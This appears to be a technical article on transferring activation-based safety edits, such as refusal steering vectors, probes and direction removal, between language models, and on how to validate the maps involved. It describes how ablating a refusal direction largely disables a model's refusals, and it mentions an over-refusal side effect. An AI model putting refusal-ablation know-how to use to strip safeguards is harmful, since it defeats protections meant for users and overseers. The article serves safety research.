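# Validating Cross-Model Activation Maps Before Using Them for Safety Edits

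## What it means to carry a safety edit from one model to another

A safety edit changes a language model's internal numbers, called activations, while it runs to make it behave more safely. Researchers usually find such an edit in one model. A cross-model activation map is a function that estimates one model's activations from another's, and it offers a way to move the edit to a second model without building it again. A map can fit well overall and still spoil the edit, so researchers need to check separately how well the map fits and whether the edit works in the second model.

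### Activations and directions

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers, often between 16 and 80. At each token position the model keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer computes something from that list and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. It is the token's initial vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. An activation is the list at one layer and one token position. You can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension per entry, which means hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

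Some human concepts seem to correspond to directions in a model's activation space. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version of this idea, that some features are approximately directions, from a strong version, that nearly all of them are. A safety edit requires only that the weak version hold for the behaviour it targets.

Refusal is the standard case. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 13 open chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations within each group, and subtracted one average from the other. They did this at many layers and positions and kept the difference that worked best. Removing this vector from a model's activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model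 refuse harmless ones.

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers. Two harmless prompts give (0, 1) and (2, 1), and two harmful prompts give (3, 5) and (5, 5). The group means are (1, 1) and (4, 5), and their difference, (3, 4), is the steering vector, which has length 5. Adding it to the second harmless prompt's activation, (2, 1), gives (5, 5), the same activation as the second harmful prompt. The later layers now receive what a harmful request would have given them, and the model refuses. Removal subtracts the part of an activation that lies along the steering vector. Doing this to (2, 1) and (5, 5) turns both into (0.8, −0.6), so the later layers receive the same input for the harmless prompt and the harmful one.

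A probe uses a direction to measure an activation instead of changing it. It multiplies each entry of the activation by the matching entry of the direction, adds up the products to get a score, and compares the score with a threshold. Shrunk to length 1, the same arrow is (0.6, 0.8). The harmless prompts then score 0.8 and 2.0 and the harmful ones 5.8 and 7.0, so any threshold between 2.0 and 5.8 separates them. Adding the steering vector to an activation raises its score by 5.

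The best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best one for steering it. In the toy model, the first number varies within each group, while the second is always 1 for harmless prompts and 5 for harmful ones. A probe therefore does best to ignore the first number, but changing only the second moves (2, 1) to (2, 5), where no harmful prompt lies. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found a similar mismatch in three real models. For truthfulness, the direction that best detected true answers shifted the models' preference for them only 21–64% as far as the difference of means did, when both disturbed neutral text equally. So a probe that still works after being moved to another model is weak evidence that a steering vector will also work there.

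Representing refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, although steering along each of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing.

Some safety edits both monitor a model's activations and change them. Anthropic prompted three open models to play 275 different characters and, separately for each model, computed an "Assistant Axis", the mean difference in activations between the usual helpful Assistant and the other characters. The edit monitors where activations fall along this axis and changes them only when they drift out of the normal range. It roughly halved the rate of harmful responses to prompts that tried to talk the model into a dangerous role, while scores on capability benchmarks held up.

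### Source model, receiving model and map

People hope to carry safety edits from one model to another so that they don't have to rebuild them each time. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice as building each tool for one model and then rebuilding it "from scratch" for the next. Developers release new models quickly, and *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) points out that the burden of rebuilding grows with every release.

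Another reason to carry an edit between models is that searching for it in a small model takes less compute than searching in a large one. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, carried a vector for talk about dogs from Gemma-2-2B to the larger Gemma-2-9B. With the vector added, the larger model continued a passage by writing about a dog-catcher and a life full of fleas, where it had previously made a remark about a new religion.

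Carrying an edit from one model to another saves more labelling for some edits than for others. Armstrong and colleagues could build a refusal direction directly in the receiving model from the same few prompts that the map needed, so carrying one over saved no labelling. For directions that score answers as correct or incorrect, the carried version outperformed any they could extract from the receiving model without labels.

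The source model is the one in which researchers found the edit, and the receiving model is the one they carry it into, though some papers use "source" the other way round. The vector can't be copied directly between models whose activations differ in length, such as Gemma-2-2B, with 2,304 numbers per activation, and Gemma-2-9B, with 3,584. Equal lengths would not help much, because the individual entries have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

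Rotating the toy model by a quarter turn changes every activation (a, b) to (−b, a), so its refusal direction changes from (3, 4) to (−4, 3). These two vectors are perpendicular, so applying the original vector unchanged to the rotated model would push the model in a direction unrelated to refusal.

To build a map, researchers run the same prompts through both models, record the paired activations, and fit a function from one set to the other. *PRISM* (2026), a study of activation edits in models that call software tools, uses a common linear form:

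A_R(x) ≈ W·A_S(x) + b

Here A_S(x) and A_R(x) are the source and receiving models' activations on the prompt x, and the matrix W and offset b are estimated from harmless prompts only. A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the offset cancels, and the carried vector is W times the original, rescaled to a standard length. For the rotated toy model, W is the quarter turn, which takes (3, 4) to (−4, 3). Real models are not rotated copies of each other, so any map between them is an approximation, and a safety edit needs one that preserves the part of the activations the edit uses.

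### What "faithful" can mean

Calling a map faithful can mean any of three things. The geometric claim is that the map predicts the receiving model's activations well. Researchers test this by comparing the map's predictions with the model's real activations on new prompts. They usually report R², the share of the variation in those activations that the map accounts for. This test doesn't require the model to generate any text.

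The functional claim is that the receiving model still works when mapped activations replace its own. Armstrong and colleagues test this by swapping a mapped activation into the receiving model partway through its computation and measuring how much its next-token probabilities change. The causal claim is that the carried edit has its intended effect in the receiving model and little other effect. Testing this requires applying the edit and checking both the targeted behaviour and others.

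A map can have a high R² and still lose the direction an edit needs, because R² averages over the whole activation space and a steering vector uses only one direction in it. If activations had 4,000 entries and varied equally in all directions, losing the refusal direction completely would lower R² by only 0.00025. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, but the problem remains when the edit's direction accounts for little of the variation across the test prompts, which is likely for refusal when nearly all of those prompts are harmless. A map with a mediocre R² can also be useful. The maps that Sadeghi and Becker fitted on neutral text accounted for only 13–47% of the variation in their truthfulness and sentiment texts, but probes carried through those maps kept most of their accuracy.

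The functional check can also miss a distorted refusal direction, because ordinary prompts rarely call for refusal and a model can respond to them normally despite the distortion. Across pairs of models, Armstrong and colleagues found only a weak relation between how much the swapped-in activations disturbed the receiving model and how well the transferred refusal vector worked (a rank correlation of −0.35, with an interval that included zero). The measure was more useful for choosing among source models for a single receiving model.

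A change in behaviour does not by itself show that a map carried over the right direction. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four small models on insecure code, after which they inserted code into answers to unrelated questions. He then took the direction associated with this fault in one model, carried it into another and subtracted it there. With a direction carried from Qwen to Llama, the number of faulty answers fell from 79 to 33 out of 115. But in all six pairs where the carried direction reduced the fault, control pushes of equal size, using random directions or directions at right angles, did comparably well. The receiving models responded to being pushed, but the experiment gives no good reason to think that the map had carried over the right direction. Control directions do not always have this effect.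 In the refusal experiments of Armstrong and colleagues, they did almost nothing.

A safety edit depends on the causal claim, because whoever installs a refusal vector is relying on the model to refuse the right requests and answer the rest. A good geometric or functional score is not enough to justify using an edit, though a poor one is reason for suspicion.

### Two costly errors

A carried edit can have no effect without any obvious sign of failure. Armstrong and colleagues fitted one of their maps only on arithmetic word problems, and the refusal vector they carried through it had 2% of the effect of the receiving model's own refusal vector. Arithmetic problems hardly differ from one another in harmfulness, so they provided almost no information about where the map should send the refusal direction. The procedure doesn't flag this failure, because the usual recipe rescales the carried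 vector to full length, which makes a vector made mostly of noise as long as a good one. The model also still writes fluent text.

The most obvious test, checking whether the edited model refuses harmful prompts, can also fail to reveal that an edit has no effect. The three models examined in *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful benchmark prompts before any editing. A team that installed a useless refusal vector and tried it on similar prompts would see over 95% refusals and might well credit the vector. Partly because the low baseline leaves so little room for improvement, *SteeringSafety* measures only the removal of refusal. Sudakov and colleagues likewise score carried vectors by how often they get a model to answer harmful requests. These results are relevant to whether a carried vector can add a safeguard, but they do not settle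 that question.

The opposite error is an edit that passes its tests but causes damage they don't measure. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal vector to Gemma 7B and asked for three benefits of yoga, the model refused on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. That edit would still get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful prompts.

Edits have wide side effects even in the model they came from. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models towards one behaviour at a time and scored 67 behaviours in the output. On average, each vector significantly shifted between 22 and 33 behaviours besides its own. A carried edit can bring these side effects with it, and may cause new ones if the map blends directions that were separate in the source model.

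When a vector carried over from another model looks weak, a team can scale it up, but a larger multiplier also changes more than the intended behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compare directions only at an equal level of side effects. A team that keeps raising the strength until the model refuses every harmful test prompt may end up with a model that refuses nearly everything and a vector that never carried refusal.

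## How maps between activation spaces are built and scored

Researchers who build a map between two models' activation spaces choose which layers and token positions to record, how to scale the activations, what kind of function to fit and how to score it. These choices affect whether a refusal vector still represents refusal after it is mapped from one model to the other.

### Collecting paired activations

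When models share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, their activations are easy to pair because every position in the text gives a pair. Bello and colleagues relied on this when they fitted maps between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on ten million tokens, mostly from The Pile, a large public text collection. Models from different families split text differently, so their positions don't line up. Sudakov and colleagues, who fitted maps among seven chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, recorded only the final token of each prompt. Every prompt has one final token, and only there has a model processed the whole prompt.

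Each prompt gives only one training pair, and the training set, LIMA, has 1,030 varied conversations. Activations in these seven models have between 1,536 and 4,096 entries. With fewer pairs than entries, infinitely many linear maps can reproduce the training pairs exactly, and most of them do badly on new prompts. A perfect score on the training prompts therefore doesn't show that a map works on others. Sudakov and colleagues scored their maps on 300 prompts outside the training set.

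Centring means subtracting each model's average activation before fitting the map. It serves the same purpose as the offset b in W·A_S(x) + b. Without either, the matrix W has to reproduce the receiving model's average activation as well as the differences between prompts, even though a steering vector consists only of differences.

Sudakov and colleagues scale the values at each layer by dividing them by one standard deviation, pooled over all entries, so that layers with large values don't dominate the fit. This doesn't equalize the entries within a layer, so an entry that varies unusually widely can still account for most of the error that the fit tries to reduce.

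### Least squares, ridge and Procrustes

Put the centred source activations into a matrix X, one column per prompt, and the receiving model's into a matrix Y with its columns in the same order. Least squares picks the W that makes the total squared error ‖Y − WX‖² as small as possible:

W = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹

YXᵀ records how each receiving entry varies with each source entry, and (XXᵀ)⁻¹ corrects for source entries that vary together. The least-squares map can rotate the source space, stretch some directions, shrink others and collapse some to zero. But the map is linear, so if one prompt lies twice as far from the source average as another in the same direction, its image also lies twice as far from the average image.

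XXᵀ has no inverse when there are fewer prompts than entries in the source activation vector, so least squares has no unique solution. Ridge regression makes the solution unique by adding a penalty λ‖W‖² on large entries of W. Researchers usually choose λ by trying several values on validation prompts.

W = YXᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Ridge allows any linear map but penalizes large ones. Its effect differs across the principal directions of the source data, which are the perpendicular directions along which the prompts vary independently. If s² is the sum of the prompts' squared deviations along one of these directions, ridge multiplies the least-squares answer for that direction by s²/(s² + λ). With λ = 10, it keeps 99% of the least-squares answer when s² = 1,000 and 9% when s² = 1. Shrinking low-variance directions is sensible when they are noise. But if the prompts hardly differ in harmfulness, ridge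 shrinks a refusal direction just as it shrinks noise, so a penalty that improves the overall score may shrink the direction an edit needs.

Orthogonal Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections. It minimises ‖Y − QX‖² over matrices Q with QᵀQ = I, which preserve every length and every angle. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition, a standard factorisation that writes any matrix as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries:

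YXᵀ = UΣVᵀ, so Q = UVᵀ

Expanding the squared error shows why. The sizes of Y and QX don't depend on Q, so minimizing the error means maximizing the trace (sum of diagonal entries) of QᵀYXᵀ. That trace equals the trace of ZΣ, where Z = VᵀQᵀU is orthogonal. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the trace is largest when Z is the identity, which gives Q = UVᵀ.

In this form, Procrustes requires both models' activations to have the same number of dimensions, though the shorter ones can be padded with zeros. If one model were a rotated copy of the other, Procrustes would recover the rotation exactly. It can never collapse a direction to zero, but it also can't stretch one.

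Suppose the source activations are (x₁, x₂), uncorrelated and each with variance 1, and the receiving activations are (2x₁, 0.5x₂). Averaged over prompts, XXᵀ is the identity and YXᵀ is the diagonal matrix diag(2, 0.5). Least squares returns diag(2, 0.5), which is the exact map. For Procrustes, the decomposition of diag(2, 0.5) has U = V = I, so Q is the identity and the map predicts (x₁, x₂). Its errors are (x₁, −0.5x₂), with variances 1 and 0.25. The receiving activations have a total variance of 4 + 0.25 = 4.25, so Procrustes leaves 1.25/4.25, or 29%, unexplained. Ridge, with λ set to a tenth of the number of prompts, makes both diagonal entries about 9% too small and leaves less than 1% of the variance unexplained.

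An overall scale factor hardly helps Procrustes here, since even the best one, 1.25, leaves 26% of the variance unexplained. Dividing each receiving entry by its own standard deviation before the fit works better. This turns (2x₁, 0.5x₂) into (x₁, x₂), which Procrustes fits perfectly, and multiplying the standard deviations back in afterwards gives the right predictions. The scaling step can therefore matter as much as the choice of method. Per-entry scaling works this well only because the stretches line up with individual entries, which isn't guaranteed in real models.

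### Evidence that linear maps carry steering vectors

None of this explains why one model's activations should be close to a linear function of another's. In June 2025 Bello and colleagues proposed the Linear Representation Transferability hypothesis for models that share a tokenizer and learned from the same data. It says that an affine map (a matrix plus an offset) can approximately convert activations at some layer of the source model into activations at some layer of the receiving model, for any text of the kind both models learned from. The hypothesis doesn't specify how accurate the approximation must be, so no particular error would refute it.

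The argument's premise is that any model trained on the same data would learn the same features, such as word meanings and grammatical patterns. A text activates a few of these features, and each model's activation is a linear projection of their strengths into that model's own space. Mapping from the source model to the receiving model means undoing the first projection and applying the second. Both steps are linear, so the map is too, provided the same features are active at the same strengths in the chosen layers.

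I think the weak point is undoing the source model's projection. Each model's space has fewer dimensions than the shared one, so projecting into it discards some information. The argument is exact only if the receiving model's projection preserves nothing that the source model's discards, which is doubtful when the source is the smaller model.

Bello's group also checked the framework on feature directions from the two Gemma models. The directions came from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a long list. The group fitted a linear map from the 9B model's 16,384 directions to the 2B model's and got a total error of about 114, well below the error for random matrices. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the directions have length 1, as is common for these autoencoders, their combined norm is 128, and an error of 114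 leaves 79% of their squared length unexplained. Random directions of length 1 would leave about 78%, because the fit has 3,584 adjustable numbers for each entry it predicts. The fit also assumes that both autoencoders list their features in the same order, but there is no reason to expect this when they are trained separately.

The steering evidence is better. The team built a refusal vector from 128 harmless and 128 harmful prompts in one Gemma model, transferred it to the other, and had GPT-4.1 judge whether the answers to harmful requests were harmless. Transferred vectors had about the same effect as native ones in both directions. But each point on the curves averages only 15 responses. At a rate of 50%, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, so a fairly large gap between transferred and native vectors could go unnoticed.

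Another test used 13 sets of two-option questions about traits such as narcissism and willingness to accept correction. For each question, Bello and colleagues measured how strongly the 9B model preferred one option, once with its native vector and once with a vector transferred from the 2B model. They then correlated the two sets of preferences, and the mean correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.98. But the same model answered the same questions both times, so the preferences would correlate strongly even if neither vector did anything. A control direction would show how much of the correlation comes from the questions.

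The paper's formula for the carried vector, Av + p, includes the offset p, although p should cancel. Adding p shifts every carried vector in the same direction, whatever behaviour the vector is for.

All of these tests stayed within one model family. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, fitted linear maps between Llama2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3.1-8B, which have different tokenizers. They recorded last-token activations on contrasting texts about a concept, such as happiness or harmfulness, and fitted W by least squares with a pseudo-inverse, which picks the smallest solution when many fit equally well. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers to 0–4% of the test prompts. Steering with a model's own harmfulness vectors raised this to 88–100%, and steering with vectors mapped from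 another model raised it to 88–98%.

The map was necessary for this. On seven other concepts, Huang and colleagues replaced the map with a random matrix, and separately copied vectors unchanged between the two Llama models, whose activations have equal length. In 23 of 35 cases the result was no better than without steering, and in the other 12 it was near 50%, which is chance on two-option questions.

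This was an easy test, however, because the maps were fitted on texts about the same concept as the vector. When the texts were about a different concept, the share of harmful answers fell to between 32% and 64% for five of the six model pairs and stayed high, at 94%, for the sixth. This drop isn't visible in the paper's main result, 17 failures in 216 cases, because the paper counts any improvement over no steering as a success. Huang and colleagues also found that maps fitted on different concepts are numerically similar, and they interpret this as a sign of shared structure. But their fit has no offset, so each map has to reproduce roughly the same average activation, which alone could explain the similarity.

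A harmfulness vector from Qwen2-0.5B produced at most 54% harmful answers in that model. Transferred to Qwen2-7B, it produced 88%, the same as the larger model's native vector. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to search for edits with less compute by using a small source model.

Researchers can also fit a map without any prompts. A language model stores one output vector for each token in its vocabulary and predicts the next token by comparing its final activation with all of them. Models in the same family share a vocabulary, so their output vectors can be paired by token. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a least-squares map on 100,000 such pairs and applied it to steering vectors from inside the model. This can work because each layer adds to the residual stream, so part of a vector added at a middle layer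 remains in the final activation.

Vectors carried this way from the 1B and 3B Llama 3 models into the 8B model mostly followed the same curve as native vectors as their strength increased. The seven behaviours included refusal, but one of the refusal questions asked whether there is a God and counted a polite non-answer as refusing, which is very different from declining a dangerous request. Carried vectors also reduced toxic text from GPT-2 models about as well as native ones in most cases.

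Researchers can fit a map on output vectors without choosing layers. But these vectors describe only which words a model is about to produce, so the map may not preserve directions that later layers use for other purposes. Lee and colleagues found that token vectors in the Gemma 2 models were poorly aligned with one another, and they tested steering only on Llama 3 and GPT-2. Bello and colleagues did transfer vectors between two Gemma 2 models, so poor alignment between token vectors doesn't rule out a useful map between activations.

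### Which layers to pair

Fitting a map on activations requires choosing a layer from each model, and models differ in depth. For example, Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers and Qwen2.5-3B has 36. The choice matters because a model builds its representation of a prompt layer by layer. If the source model doesn't yet represent a concept at the chosen layer, no matrix can recover it from that layer's activations.

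The usual rule pairs layers at the same relative depth, so layer 18 of 36 goes with layer 8 of 16. Bello and colleagues endorse the rule, but the maps they list pair layer 20 of the 2B model's 26 layers (77% depth) with layer 20 of the 9B model's 42 (48% depth). Their vectors still transferred, so closely matching relative depth can't be necessary.

Sudakov and colleagues introduced MATCHA, which learns the pairing from data and is mainly used for probes. It maps the receiving model's activations into the source model's space, where the probe scores them, so the probe doesn't have to be moved. The paper calls the source model the "target" because the probe belongs to it.

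For each layer of the source model, MATCHA learns a fixed vector called a query. For each layer of the receiving model, it computes a vector called a key from the activation on the current prompt. A softmax turns the dot products of queries and keys into positive weights that add up to 1. MATCHA uses these weights to average the receiving model's activations across layers, multiplies the result by one matrix shared across layers, and adds a correction from a small neural network. Training adjusts all the parts together to reduce the mean squared error, the squared difference between predicted and real activations averaged over all entries.

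The experiments covered all 42 ordered pairs of seven models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. The learned weights broadly follow relative depth, but each layer draws on a band of neighbouring layers. Restricting MATCHA to the single highest-weighted layer made retrieval scores substantially worse.

Sudakov and colleagues also trained versions that kept the matrix and the small network but fixed the layer weights in advance, to isolate the effect of the pairing. One version based the weights on relative depth, and another computed CKA, a similarity score from 0 to 1, for every pair of layers and turned the scores into weights with a softmax. They also tested an existing method based on optimal transport, which looks for the way to turn one model's pattern of activations into the other's with the least total change.

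They scored these methods partly by retrieval. Precision at 1 is the share of real source-model activations whose nearest mapped activation comes from the same prompt. Recall at 1 is the share of mapped activations whose nearest real activation comes from the same prompt. With 300 test prompts, guessing would score about 0.003 on either. They also transferred a probe that predicts whether a model answers a trivia question correctly, and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random correct case above a random incorrect one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. The researchers grouped the model pairs by which model has more layers, and the ranges below span the three groups.

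| Layer pairing | Precision at 1 | Recall at 1 | Carried-probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA (learned) | 0.96–0.97 | 0.81–0.85 | 0.66–0.69 |
| Relative depth | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.76 | 0.65–0.66 |
| CKA weights | 0.46–0.56 | 0.54–0.63 | 0.55–0.60 |
| Optimal transport | 0.34–0.43 | 0.03–0.04 | 0.64–0.65 |

Learning the pairing clearly helps retrieval. CKA may have done poorly because the softmax turns scores of 0.9 and 0.5 into weights that differ by a factor of only 1.5, so that version probably blended far too many layers. Its result doesn't count against using CKA to pick a single best layer.

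Sudakov and colleagues suggest that the right pairing changes from prompt to prompt, because versions trained with the same weights for every prompt did worse. In their appendix, however, they also tested a version that averaged the trained MATCHA's weights over validation prompts and then held them fixed. It had the lowest mean squared error in 21 of the 42 pairs, compared with 15 for the full method, but it failed badly on several others, so fixed weights are not a safe replacement.

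The AUC column matters most to anyone who wants to use a probe. MATCHA matches about 96% of activations to the right prompt, yet its carried probes reach an AUC of only 0.66 to 0.69. How much of the shortfall comes from the map depends on the native ceiling, which is the AUC of a probe used on the model it was built in. The map would have lost very little if the native AUC were 0.70, but about half of the probe's advantage over guessing if it were 0.85. The scores in the appendix table captioned "transfer-free ceiling" change with the mapping method, so they are carried-probe scores and don't provide this ceiling.

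Even without a ceiling, the table shows that retrieval is a poor guide to how well a probe transfers. Optimal transport almost never finds the right prompt in the recall test, but its probes come within 0.02 to 0.04 of MATCHA's and beat those of the CKA version, which retrieves far better. Reconstruction error is also an unreliable guide. A version of MATCHA without the small neural network did not have the lowest mean squared error on any pair, but its transferred probes scored highest on 11 pairs, against 9 for the full method. In the steering test, MATCHA's transferred vectors had the largest effect on average, though the effect varied widely between pairs.

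### What the scores leave out

R² compares a map's error with the error of always guessing the average activation ȳ:

R² = 1 − Σ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ‖y − ȳ‖²

Here y is a real activation, ŷ is the map's prediction, and the sums run over test prompts. In the diag(2, 0.5) example, Procrustes has an overall R² of 0.71. The first entry has an R² of 0.75, and the second has an R² of zero because its error variance of 0.25 equals its total variance. You can't see that zero from the overall R². It also doesn't show that the direction is lost, because Procrustes gets the direction of the second entry exactly right and only its size wrong. A steering vector along that direction would be correct after rescaling.

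R² also depends on how varied the test prompts are. If a map leaves 40% of the variance unexplained on one set of prompts, its R² is 0.6. On a set with four times the variance and the same error, it leaves 10% unexplained and its R² is 0.9, although the map is no more accurate.

Mean squared error has no such baseline, so its size depends on the scale of the target model's activations. MATCHA used Llama-3.2-1B's activations to predict those of two other models, with an error of 0.071 for Llama-3.2-3B and 7.8 for Gemma-2-2B. The Gemma error was about 110 times as large because Gemma's activations are larger numbers. After scaling, Gemma had the lower validation error, at 0.09 compared with 0.17 for the Llama model.

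The scaled error is also easy to misread. A scaled error of 0.09 doesn't imply an R² of 0.91, because the standard deviation pools all entries and so counts fixed differences between them as variation. For example, an entry that is always 50 while its neighbours are near 0 greatly increases the standard deviation, but any map with an offset predicts it correctly.

Retrieval accuracy depends on which prompts are in the candidate set. Fitted maps tend to predict activations too close to the average, which hurts recall more than precision and may explain why MATCHA's recall is lower than its precision. Reporting precision alone therefore makes a map look better than it is.

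The larger problem is that LIMA's prompts range from factual questions to creative writing, so their activations probably lie far apart and even a rough map is enough to match them correctly. If prompts typically differed by 10 units in topic and 1 unit in harmfulness, a map that erased harmfulness completely would still match nearly all of them. A more relevant retrieval test would include, for each harmful request, a harmless one with almost the same wording, so that matching them correctly would require the map to preserve the difference between them.

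## What a map does to steering vectors, probes and projections

Steering vectors, probes and projections that remove a direction each need a different rule for mapping them from one model to another, and using the wrong rule can spoil an edit even when the map is exact.

The rules are easiest to follow with activations written as rows. The map from the source model to the receiving model is then

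h' = hP + b

where h is a source activation, h' is the matching activation in the receiving model, b is the offset, and P is the transpose of the matrix W used so far.

### Steering vectors

Adding a steering vector v in the source model turns h into h + v. The map sends these two activations to hP + b and (h + v)P + b, and the difference between them is

(h + v)P + b − (hP + b) = vP

The offset and h both cancel, so the same mapped vector vP applies to every prompt. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) leave the offset out accordingly in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. Bello and colleagues add it, which gives vP + b in this notation.

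The offset b can change a steering vector's direction. The vectors v and −v push the source model in opposite directions, so their carried versions should also be opposites, but the offset makes them b + vP and b − vP. If b is as long as vP and perpendicular to it, each carried vector is 45 degrees from its intended direction, and the two are only 90 degrees apart. If b is much longer than vP, both point almost along b, so a vector for refusing and a vector for complying push the receiving model in nearly the same direction. Rescaling the carried vectors doesn't help, because it changes only their length. The Gemma vectors that Bello's group carried worked about as well as native ones, so the offset was probably small compared with vP in that pair, but this isn't guaranteed for other pairs.

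Some evidence suggests that differences between activations match across models better than the activations themselves. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) equalized the variance of each model's activations in every direction, then rotated one model's activations onto another's. Across pairs of language models, the difference between two concepts, such as dog and cat, had an average cosine similarity of 0.91, compared with 0.36 for single concepts. Part of this gap arises because the activation for a single concept includes the model's average activation, which cancels when one concept is subtracted from another. But differences between inputs barely matched across untrained networks, so the match across trained ones reflects something they learned.

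Armstrong and colleagues instead map the activations of the prompts that define the source vector, then subtract one group's mean from the other's. For an affine map this would give vP, but they also scale every activation to length 1 before and after mapping, which isn't a linear step. The scaling made a large difference in one model, Phi-3-mini. Removing its own refusal direction left 13% of harmful prompts refused when the direction was computed from raw activations, but 81% when it was computed from scaled ones. Directions mapped into Phi-3-mini had the same weakness, which a better map would not have fixed.

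### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe with direction w, written as a column, gives a source activation the score hw. In the receiving model only h' is available, so the probe needs a return map that estimates the source activation from it, h ≈ h'Q + c. Substituting this into the score gives

hw ≈ h'(Qw) + cw

The reading direction in the receiving model is therefore Qw. The constant cw shifts every score equally, so it doesn't change the probe's ranking of prompts or its AUC. However, a monitor with a fixed threshold will flag the wrong prompts unless the threshold moves by the same amount.

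Sadeghi and Becker tested swapping the two rules, using maps between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Probes carried with Q kept 81–91% of the native probe's advantage over guessing. Carried with P, as if they were steering vectors, they kept 62–87% in Llama and Qwen but between −10% and 17% in Gemma. The reverse mistake was just as damaging for steering vectors from Gemma, which had 62–81% of the native effect under the right rule and between −13% and 7% under the probe rule. All the maps came from the same neutral texts, so the choice of rule caused these differences.

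The mismatch between detecting and steering persists after the move to another model. Sadeghi and Becker used the steering rule to carry over one of the source model's best truthfulness probes and steer with it. It had 15–56% of the native steering vector's effect, compared with 44–69% for the carried difference of means. That ordering may not hold for every behaviour. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared differences of means with logistic regression, which fits a direction to separate two classes, inside a single Llama model. For deception and awareness of high stakes, logistic regression detected better and the difference of means steered better, but the pattern reversed for sycophancy. It is worth testing a direction in the source model on the task it will perform in the receiving model, whether detection or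 steering.

A sparse autoencoder uses both rules at once. Its encoder reads an activation along thousands of directions, the columns of a matrix E, and a function σ switches most of the resulting features off. Its decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up writing directions, the rows of a matrix D. With offsets e and d, the features are f = σ(hE + e) and the rebuilt activation is fD + d. To use it in the receiving model, Chen's group bring h' back to the source model, run the autoencoder there and send the result forward. All the steps outside σ are affine, so they collapse into a new autoencoder:

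| Part | In the source model | In the receiving model |
|---|---|---|
| Reading directions | E | QE |
| Encoder offset | e | cE + e |
| Writing directions | D | DP |
| Decoder offset | d | dP + b |

The offsets matter here because cE changes how strongly an activation must point along a reading direction before the feature switches on. To use just one feature as a steering vector, one can multiply its row of D by P and ignore the offsets.

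### Removing a direction

Removing a unit direction r from a source activation gives h − (h·r)r. The edit first reads how much of r the activation contains and then subtracts that much of r. In the receiving model the reading follows the probe rule and the subtraction follows the steering rule:

h' − (h'Qr + cr) rP

The constant cr does not cancel. Leaving it out subtracts the wrong amount from every activation, by the same margin each time.

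A small example shows why both directions are necessary. Take the stretching map from the last section, P = diag(2, 0.5), with no offsets, and let r = (1, 1)/√2. The exact return map is Q = diag(0.5, 2). The writing direction rP is then (2, 0.5)/√2 and the reading direction Qr is (0.5, 2)/√2. The cosine between them is

(2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2) / (2² + 0.5²) = 2/4.25 ≈ 0.47

so they are about 62 degrees apart, although they represent the same source direction.

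The source activation (3, 1) corresponds to (6, 0.5) in the receiving model. The direction r measures the sum of the two source entries, 4, which the edit should remove. The difference between them, 2, is other content that the edit should not change. The table shows three ways to remove the direction in the receiving model, with the last two columns translated back into the source model's terms. The bottom two rows use one carried direction, scaled to length 1, for both reading and writing.

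| Removal in the receiving model | Resulting activation | Content to remove | Other content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (6, 0.5) | 4 | 2 |
| Read with Qr, write with rP | (2, −0.5) | 0 | 2 |
| rP for both | (0.24, −0.94) | −1.76 | 2 |
| Qr for both | (5.53, −1.38) | 0 | 5.53 |

With rP alone, the edit removes too much and leaves a negative amount. But for the source activation (1, 3), it removes too little and leaves +1.76, so the error depends on content unrelated to r. With Qr alone, the score falls to zero as intended, which would look like complete success on a probe, but the other content nearly triples.

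The two carried directions line up for every r only if PPᵀ is a multiple of the identity, so P must be a rotation or reflection, possibly with uniform scaling. If P stretches some directions more than others, the two can still line up for particular choices of r, such as (1, 0) in this example. Dividing each entry by its standard deviation before a Procrustes fit doesn't avoid the problem. The fitted matrix is a rotation, but the complete map includes the rescaling on both sides, which makes it diag(2, 0.5) again here.

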